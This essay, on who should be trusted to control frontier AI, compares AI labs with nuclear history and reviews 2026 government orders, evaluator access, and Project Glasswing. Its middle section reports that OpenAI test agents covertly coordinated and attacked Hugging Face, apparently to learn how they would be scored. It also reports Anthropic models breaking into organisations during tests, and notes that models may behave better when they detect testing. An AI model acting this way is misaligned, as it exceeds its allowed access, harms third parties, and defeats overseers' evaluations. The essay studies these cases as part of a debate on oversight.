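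Outsiders with legal powers had more influence. When OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a more ordinary company in 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to drop their objections. They won conditions, including a say for the nonprofit's safety committee. Musk, who had left the board in 2018, sued, claiming that Altman and the others had betrayed the charity he had helped to fund. He lost in May 2026 because he had brought the case too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its founding promises.

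### Presidents and chief executives

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in War on the Rocks in September 2026, Gibbons uses nuclear weapons to explain what is wrong with this sort of control. She compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of AI companies, who decide when to release models that could eventually help others do enormous harm. She quotes a former colleague of Altman's who did not think he should have "his finger on the button".

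Despite the similarity, Gibbons argues, a president who behaves badly faces checks that an AI executive does not. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, the cabinet can declare him unfit, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. An AI executive is not elected and answers to investors. Gibbons does not think goodwill is enough, so she wants rules that apply to every company.

She concedes that there are doubts about how well the checks on a president work in practice. Those checks would be of little use in a nuclear crisis, when he might have only minutes to decide. Releasing a model takes months, so a regulator or a board would have time to intervene, and in that respect AI companies should be easier to check than presidents. In 2026, however, few people outside the companies had the information or the authority to intervene.

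### Promises and accidents in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It changed this promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's new policy lets it carry on when it is in a close race. This follows from the argument on which the company was founded, that a careful company that stopped would leave the field to careless ones. But a company in a close race is under the most pressure to cut corners, and Anthropic judges for itself how large its lead is. Outsiders can learn what the company intends from its promise, but they cannot rely on it, because Anthropic can rewrite the promise once it becomes too hard to keep.

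Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the use of its models in autonomous weapons and surveillance, and the Department of Defense ended its contract and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Gibbons reports that courts found the label unlawful. Even someone who disagrees with the limits can count this as evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put its principles before its revenue.

A well-meaning company can still do harm if it cannot control what it builds. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, on computers it believed were sealed off from the internet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up without permission. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how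 the test would score them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. It reported a fourth incident in September. Both companies deserve some credit for their response. They suspended part of their work, and OpenAI shelved a model that did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. Even so, two of the laboratories that had asked the public to trust their care had accidentally attacked other people's computers, and neither noticed quickly. This matters more than a similar lapse at an ordinary software company, because these founders had argued that the main danger was a technical mistake by whoever built AGI first.

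### The order of 12 June

If the laboratories cannot appoint themselves as the trusted group, the obvious alternative is for the government to choose it. The US government tried this twice in the summer of 2026.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not immediately separate foreign nationals from its other users, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that an official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department.

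Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. In the demonstration it reviewed, the jailbreak had been used to find a few minor, known software flaws. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It said outside testers, including the government, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak was enough to recall a model, no company could release a new model.

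Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the flaw look small, but the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge between the two accounts. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and asked that it do so under a law with a fair and open process. Inman had similarly conceded in 1979 that the government should have to prove its case on cryptography.

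Nationality was also a strange way to pick a trusted group. It is easy to write into an order, but an American criminal could have kept his access while Anthropic's foreign safety researchers lost theirs. The Manhattan Project relied on British scientists and refugees, and a similar rule would have excluded Fermi until he became a citizen in 1944.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of companies that defend computer networks or run essential infrastructure, Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to DW, Anthropic had by then agreed to look actively for security risks and to cooperate with the government. In CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick describes two weeks of work with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

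### Twenty approved customers

OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. On 26 June it released its GPT-5.6 models to only about 20 companies, and the government had approved each company. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had been showing the models to officials for a month. It had expected that it might have to release them gradually, but had not expected officials to vet every customer.

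OpenAI went along with this as a short-term step, but said in the same announcement that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked the government "picking the customers".

The legal basis was unclear. In an executive order signed on 2 June, President Trump asked agencies to set up a system in which companies could volunteer early access to a new model. The government would have up to 30 days with the model before a wider release, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI described its own restrictions as voluntary. TAG24's *CIA Director John Ratcliffe describes advanced AI as "digital nuclear weapons"* reported that critics thought the government had in effect created a licensing scheme. Ratcliffe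 made the comparison at a conference on 30 June to defend the government's firmness.

After more testing by the Commerce Department, OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had cleared the release. A White House official denied this, saying that the order of 2 June ruled out compulsory licensing and that "no such permission is required or granted". But Lutnick had used the word "approve" about Anthropic's model a week earlier.

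A company that fails to get a licence can ask for reasons and go to court. If officially nobody has refused anything, it has no decision to appeal, and customers left off the list have nobody to complain to. Gladstone had disliked the licences to export machinery for much the same reason. The companies with the best contacts in Washington will usually do well under such a system, whether or not they are the most careful.

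There is still a good argument for involving the government. It has intelligence about foreign attackers that companies lack, it owns no shares in them, and voters can remove it. But officials need a published standard for deciding who may use a model, and in June they did not have one. Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that lawmakers were attacking the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" while officials and companies worked on safety measures in secret.

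### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested finished models shortly before release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before customers see it, as OpenAI's agents did. The danger also depends on things that testing the model does not reveal, such as whether the company monitors it everywhere it runs. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Apollo sells evaluations and wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument about timing is hard to dispute after the attack on Hugging Face. In 1946, Lilienthal's consultants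 had reached a similar conclusion about atomic plants.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that the company should answer to the public for its decisions, but argues that it cannot publish everything because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. Independent evaluators would see the evidence and report their conclusions. They should own no shares in the company and not depend on it for money. Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October.

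Six employees of METR now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the access of the company's own risk staff. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged papers or the architecture of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

| Level | What the evaluator sees | Right to publish | Example |
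|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What it needs for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| 2 | More internal information | Without approval, though Anthropic can require some deletions | None announced |
| 3 | Nearly what an employee sees | Much the same as level 2 | METR |

METR can complain in public about a deletion as long as it does not reveal what was deleted. That puts it in a better position than the academics who advised the NSA in 1980 without seeing any of its evidence. This permission was hard to get. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. The same facts can be valuable to a competitor and essential for judging a risk, so companies and evaluators will probably keep arguing about deletions.

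On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought OpenAI had chosen well and deserved credit for acting without being forced to, but that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

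Both companies choose their own evaluators. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if it owns no shares. METR also has a reason to be strict, because its reputation rests on its independence, but a company could always pick a less demanding organisation next time.

### A standards body and the White House accord

Hassabis has argued for a check that the companies would not choose themselves. He told The Guardian in October 2023 that governments might begin with a scientific panel like the one on climate change and eventually build an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to audit AI. In 2025 the United Nations agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI, but governments have not created an international inspectorate. DeepMind's history lends his proposal some support, since he had already tried to check its parent company with a board of advisers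 and a special legal structure, and neither lasted.

The United States chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarised its main parts as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The day before the signing, PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) quoted analysts and former government evaluators who warned that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be trying to set the terms of their own supervision.

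Auditors need checking too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a loophole in the accord and asked who would audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited assessments, so she would benefit from a rule that required them, but the question is fair. Congress faced the same question about financial auditors after Enron, whose accountants had approved its books, collapsed in 2001. It created a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, but there is no such board for AI auditors.

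CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates set for the accord on 3 December, when officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will keep the models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it should meet minimum standards for its controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is complying.

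The dates make it easier for journalists and customers to notice a company that has done nothing, but they do not give anyone the power to act on it. The accord is not legally binding, and neither METR nor the new auditors can stop a company from training or releasing a model they think is dangerous.

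## Does restriction calm rivals, and what does it cost everyone else?

A careful and well-supervised group can still do harm by holding a technology that others want. If its rivals hurry to build their own, the group will have helped start the race it cited as its reason for going first. The people it shuts out may also lose protection they needed.

### Stalin before and after Hiroshima

Soviet physicists were studying chain reactions before the Manhattan Project existed. In 1941 Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated that a bomb might need only about 10 kilograms of explosive material, but the German invasion interrupted their work before they could publish it. David Holloway, a Stanford historian who wrote a leading book on the Soviet bomb, describes what followed in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview*, recorded in 2018. A British report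 concluding that a bomb was possible reached Moscow in October 1941, but Beria suspected a trap and nobody acted on it. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942. As late as May 1945, when Soviet spies had already supplied a good deal of information about the American plutonium bomb, Beria and the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, were asking for only 400 more people for the main laboratory.

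Stalin made the bomb his top priority two weeks after Hiroshima. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on "a Russian scale" and spare no expense, even though the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about a third of them in Eastern Europe, where most were mining uranium.

Stalin had known about the secret American project for years without hurrying, so the destruction of Hiroshima explains the Soviet crash programme better than secrecy by itself does. Holloway thinks the attack took Stalin by surprise, and says in American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* that the Soviet leaders saw it as directed against them. They were about to enter the war with Japan in return for territory, and they feared that Japan would surrender first.

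American policy after Hiroshima did nothing to calm Soviet leaders. Holloway finds no discussion between Washington and Moscow about what the bomb meant for the two countries until the United Nations talks opened in June 1946. Secretary of State Byrnes hoped the monopoly would give him leverage. Stalin expected this and decided to look unafraid, telling a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. Soviet intelligence also knew that General Groves had ordered the bombing of a German uranium plant, and that American troops had removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from what became the Soviet zone.

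Holloway thinks Stalin "would have wanted his own bomb" even under a friendlier policy. He began his book agreeing with Niels Bohr that an early approach might have led to cooperation, but he changed his mind. Stalin expected another great war in twenty or thirty years, and he was also spending heavily on rockets, radar and jet aircraft. According to an essay from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, he wanted the bomb as a mark of great-power status and was less impressed by its military usefulness.

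Holloway still thinks President Truman should have told Stalin plainly at Potsdam, as Truman's advisers had recommended, that the Americans were building a bomb and knew he was working on one too. This might have reduced the bitterness afterwards, although Holloway admits that Stalin could have taken it as a threat. On this evidence, American policy probably had more effect on how fast the Soviet Union built its bomb, and on how much the two governments distrusted each other, than on whether it built one. The failure of the Baruch Plan fits this view, since Stalin had already ordered the bomb built by then.

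### Britain builds its own

Britain had better reason than the Soviet Union to feel cheated, because the Americans had promised it a share. At Hyde Park in September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a note agreeing that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. Someone filed Roosevelt's copy among naval papers, apparently thinking that "tube alloys", the British code name for the bomb project, had to do with ships, and after his death American officials could not find it. In November 1945 Truman signed another promise of "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then made most of that cooperation illegal.

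In October 1946 British ministers discussed whether Britain could afford an enrichment plant. According to an official who was there, the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, complained about how the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, had just spoken to him and insisted that Britain must have a bomb with a Union Jack on it. Six ministers approved the bomb in January 1947 without consulting the full cabinet. Britain tested its first bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952.

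The United States had kept its nuclear secrets from its ally Britain for six years, and Britain had spent scarce money rediscovering many of them. In 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb, Congress changed the law and the two countries resumed sharing weapon designs.

Britain had wanted the bomb all along, so this is not a clear case of restriction creating a new nuclear power. The British government decided in 1941 to build a bomb, and in December 1945, before the Act, ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium. The exclusion mostly removed the option of relying on a joint programme. The Americans also had some reason for caution. In early 1950 the allies were discussing a closer partnership when British police arrested Klaus Fuchs for spying, and the talks collapsed.

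### Laboratories founded out of distrust

The AGI laboratories were supposed to reassure people that somebody careful was in charge, but they did little to reassure each other. Musk and Altman set up OpenAI because they did not trust Google with DeepMind's work, and Anthropic's founders included seven people who had left OpenAI.

Musk incorporated another AI company, xAI, in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In April he complained that OpenAI had become closed and profit-driven, and said he would build a truth-seeking AI. In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman the year before, co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The company promised to release no product before a safe superintelligence and to shield its researchers from commercial pressure. This was close to the secluded research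 centre Hassabis had once imagined, except that there were now several rivals.

Distrust was one motive among several. Investors were offering enormous sums, and ambitious researchers often want to run their own laboratory. Sutskever said little about his reasons when he left OpenAI. But nobody in this sequence decided that they could leave the work to a trusted developer and do something else.

All these founders could say that someone would build AGI anyway. Suppose there are five laboratories, each willing to stop if the other four stopped. Any one of them can truthfully say that stopping alone would change little, yet the five could stop together. The founders' argument explains why a worried person would join an existing race, but it also treats the race as something founders could not affect. Each founder who acted on it gave the next one another competitor to cite.

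Some of the competition would have come anyway. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Chinese companies had their own reasons to build on it. If Altman and Musk had stayed out, somebody would probably still have built a large language model, though perhaps later and with less money. Even a delay of two or three years would matter to anyone who thinks safety research needs time.

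People can also keep acting on the premise after the facts no longer support it. Most of the physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared a German one. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was not close to having a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British mission, then left Los Alamos, but almost everyone else stayed.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, reject a similar excuse for publishing dangerous research, that another group will soon publish it anyway. They think a researcher should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" A founder deciding whether to start a laboratory could ask the same question. The founder might still decide to build if some rivals would never cooperate, but would then have to say which rivals and why.

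### The ciphers that stayed behind

Restriction can also make a technology less safe for people it was not meant to harm. American export rules in the 1990s limited the length of the keys used to encrypt messages and of the public keys that a browser and a website use to set up a connection. Public keys have to be longer than message keys because attackers have better methods than trying every value. The public keys in export versions had 512 bits.

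An encrypted web connection uses a cipher chosen from those that both the browser and the website support. Software makers therefore added the weak export ciphers to the options. After January 2000 American companies no longer needed them, but many website operators kept them so that old browsers could still connect. Modern browsers did not normally request the weak ciphers, so keeping them seemed harmless.

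On 3 March 2015 researchers in Paris and elsewhere announced a flaw called FREAK. Bugs in several popular browsers allowed an attacker positioned between a user and a website to make them fall back on export encryption, which was by then weak enough to break. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) at the University of Michigan scanned the internet to see how many websites still accepted it:

| Group of encrypted websites | Accepting export keys on 3 March 2015 | Later in the Michigan scans |
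|---|---|---|
| Servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All servers | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Servers at the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% |

A week after the announcement, the sites still at risk included those of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Threatpost (2016) reported that breaking one server's key had cost about $100.

Two months later another group found Logjam. This flaw was in the rules for setting up the connection, so it affected every modern browser, not only those with a particular bug. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) reported that 3.4 per cent of sites with trusted certificates were vulnerable, as were 8.4 per cent of encrypted sites at the million most popular domains (about 45,000 of the 539,000 scanned). In a later version of the paper, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2019), they traced the weak option to the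 old export restrictions and said that many servers had kept it for compatibility. Browser makers responded by refusing short keys.

These percentages count sites that an attacker could have exploited, not people who lost data. The government was not solely to blame, since operators had fifteen years to remove the weak ciphers. But repealing the limit did not remove the weakened products that companies had made to comply with it. After the repeal, the intelligence agencies could benefit from the limit only by exploiting those leftovers, while everyone else still carried the risk.

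### When publication helps defenders more

Restricting a cipher weakened the defenders' own tool. Other kinds of knowledge help both attackers and defenders, so the balance is harder to judge. Shevlane and Dafoe addressed this problem after the argument over GPT-2. They noticed that both sides had borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. One of the students who reproduced the model objected that such delays often last only about a month.

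Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge without the publication, and whether they can use it. Publication makes the most difference to attackers who can apply a discovery but could not have made it themselves. Who they are depends on what the researcher releases. A scientific insight mainly helps experts, while trained weights help people who could never have afforded the training.

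Defenders also benefit only if the knowledge is new to them, someone works on a solution, an effective one exists, and they can deliver it to everyone at risk. Software usually meets these conditions. Within weeks, programmers can often write a patch that removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret gives limited protection.

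A paper on how to make a virus helps defenders much less if nobody can make a vaccine, and HIV still has none after decades of work. Nuclear knowledge is even less useful for defence, because the design of a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better shelter. Even an ordinary lock can be hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its other keys, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where people were used to publishing flaws.

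Attacks that use AI often exploit people's habits, which can't be patched like software. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People could protect themselves by distrusting familiar voices, but that would make ordinary life harder. Software that detects fakes may help, but it would have to run on private calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and would do so more often than publishing software flaws.

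They left out the benefits of open science to the economy and to knowledge, so their test is not enough on its own to decide whether to publish. They also wrote before AI systems could find serious software flaws in large numbers. Defenders can repair these flaws, so a model that finds them falls nearer the favourable end of the scale, as long as the repairs arrive in time.

### Letting the defenders go first

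On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* instead describes a programme to give defenders a "head start". The first to get access were eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million for open-source security groups.

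The argument depends on other companies catching up. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. If defenders found and fixed the worst flaws before then, attackers would have less to exploit. The programmer Simon Willison accepted this reasoning on the day the project was announced, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

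Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Its figures for serious flaws there show where the work slowed down:

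| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some that maintainers asked to see before anyone had checked them. If the rest of the estimates were as accurate as those that people checked, the scans had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. To repair them all in 6 to 12 months, maintainers would have to patch 75 to 150 a week, but by 22 May they had patched only 75 in total. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

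Anthropic admitted that the low number reflected a real problem. It also pointed out, fairly, that it was still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gave a wider count for the same date, with 97 of 1,596 reported findings (about 6 per cent) patched.

Outsiders had trouble checking the larger claims. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought something was odd about the data, objected to having to take the company's word, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic said that publishing details before users had installed the patches would endanger them. That is a good reason to withhold details of an unpatched flaw. But Garrity (2026), who tracks software flaws for the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic had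 not updated its public ledger of disclosures for months after 22 May, and the danger to users is not a reason to stop updating the totals.

### The organisations left outside

All 40 companies first offered access to Mythos were from the United States, according to an Agence France-Presse report relayed in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. The Decoder reported that most European cybersecurity agencies had had little contact with Anthropic, while the British government was already testing the model.

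Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said in April that all relevant institutions should have access to Anthropic's Mythos model "to avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). His chief bank supervisor urged European governments to press Washington for access (it-daily, *Bundesbank pushes EU to demand access to Anthropic's Mythos*). Schaefer's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026) described European banks, software companies and governments as unable to test their defences against the model. By late May, the European Commission was sending officials to San Francisco to ask for access (Bloomberg, *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026).

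Organizations left off the list did lose something, but less than it sounds. A German bank that runs Microsoft's software benefits when Microsoft uses the model to repair it, even if the bank has no access to the model. But the bank can't use the model to repair programs it wrote itself, while an American competitor on the list can. A small group can therefore protect many outsiders if its members maintain software that everyone uses. That is a better reason for choosing them than their size or nationality.

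On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that an attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools, so the roughly 200 it had chosen were perhaps one in a thousand of those. Foreign members soon found that their access also depended on the US government. Bertuzzi (2026) reported for Euronews that officials in Brussels criticised the order of 12 June, which covered the newer Mythos 5, as discriminatory.

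Anthropic has since moved from invitations to applications. By November 2026, its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page offered the latest model to vetted security teams and life scientists. The public could use the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit help in risky areas. Outsiders get most of the benefit this way without waiting for a place on a list. But a small company that wants the full cyber functions to test its own network still has to apply, and Anthropic decides whether it qualifies.
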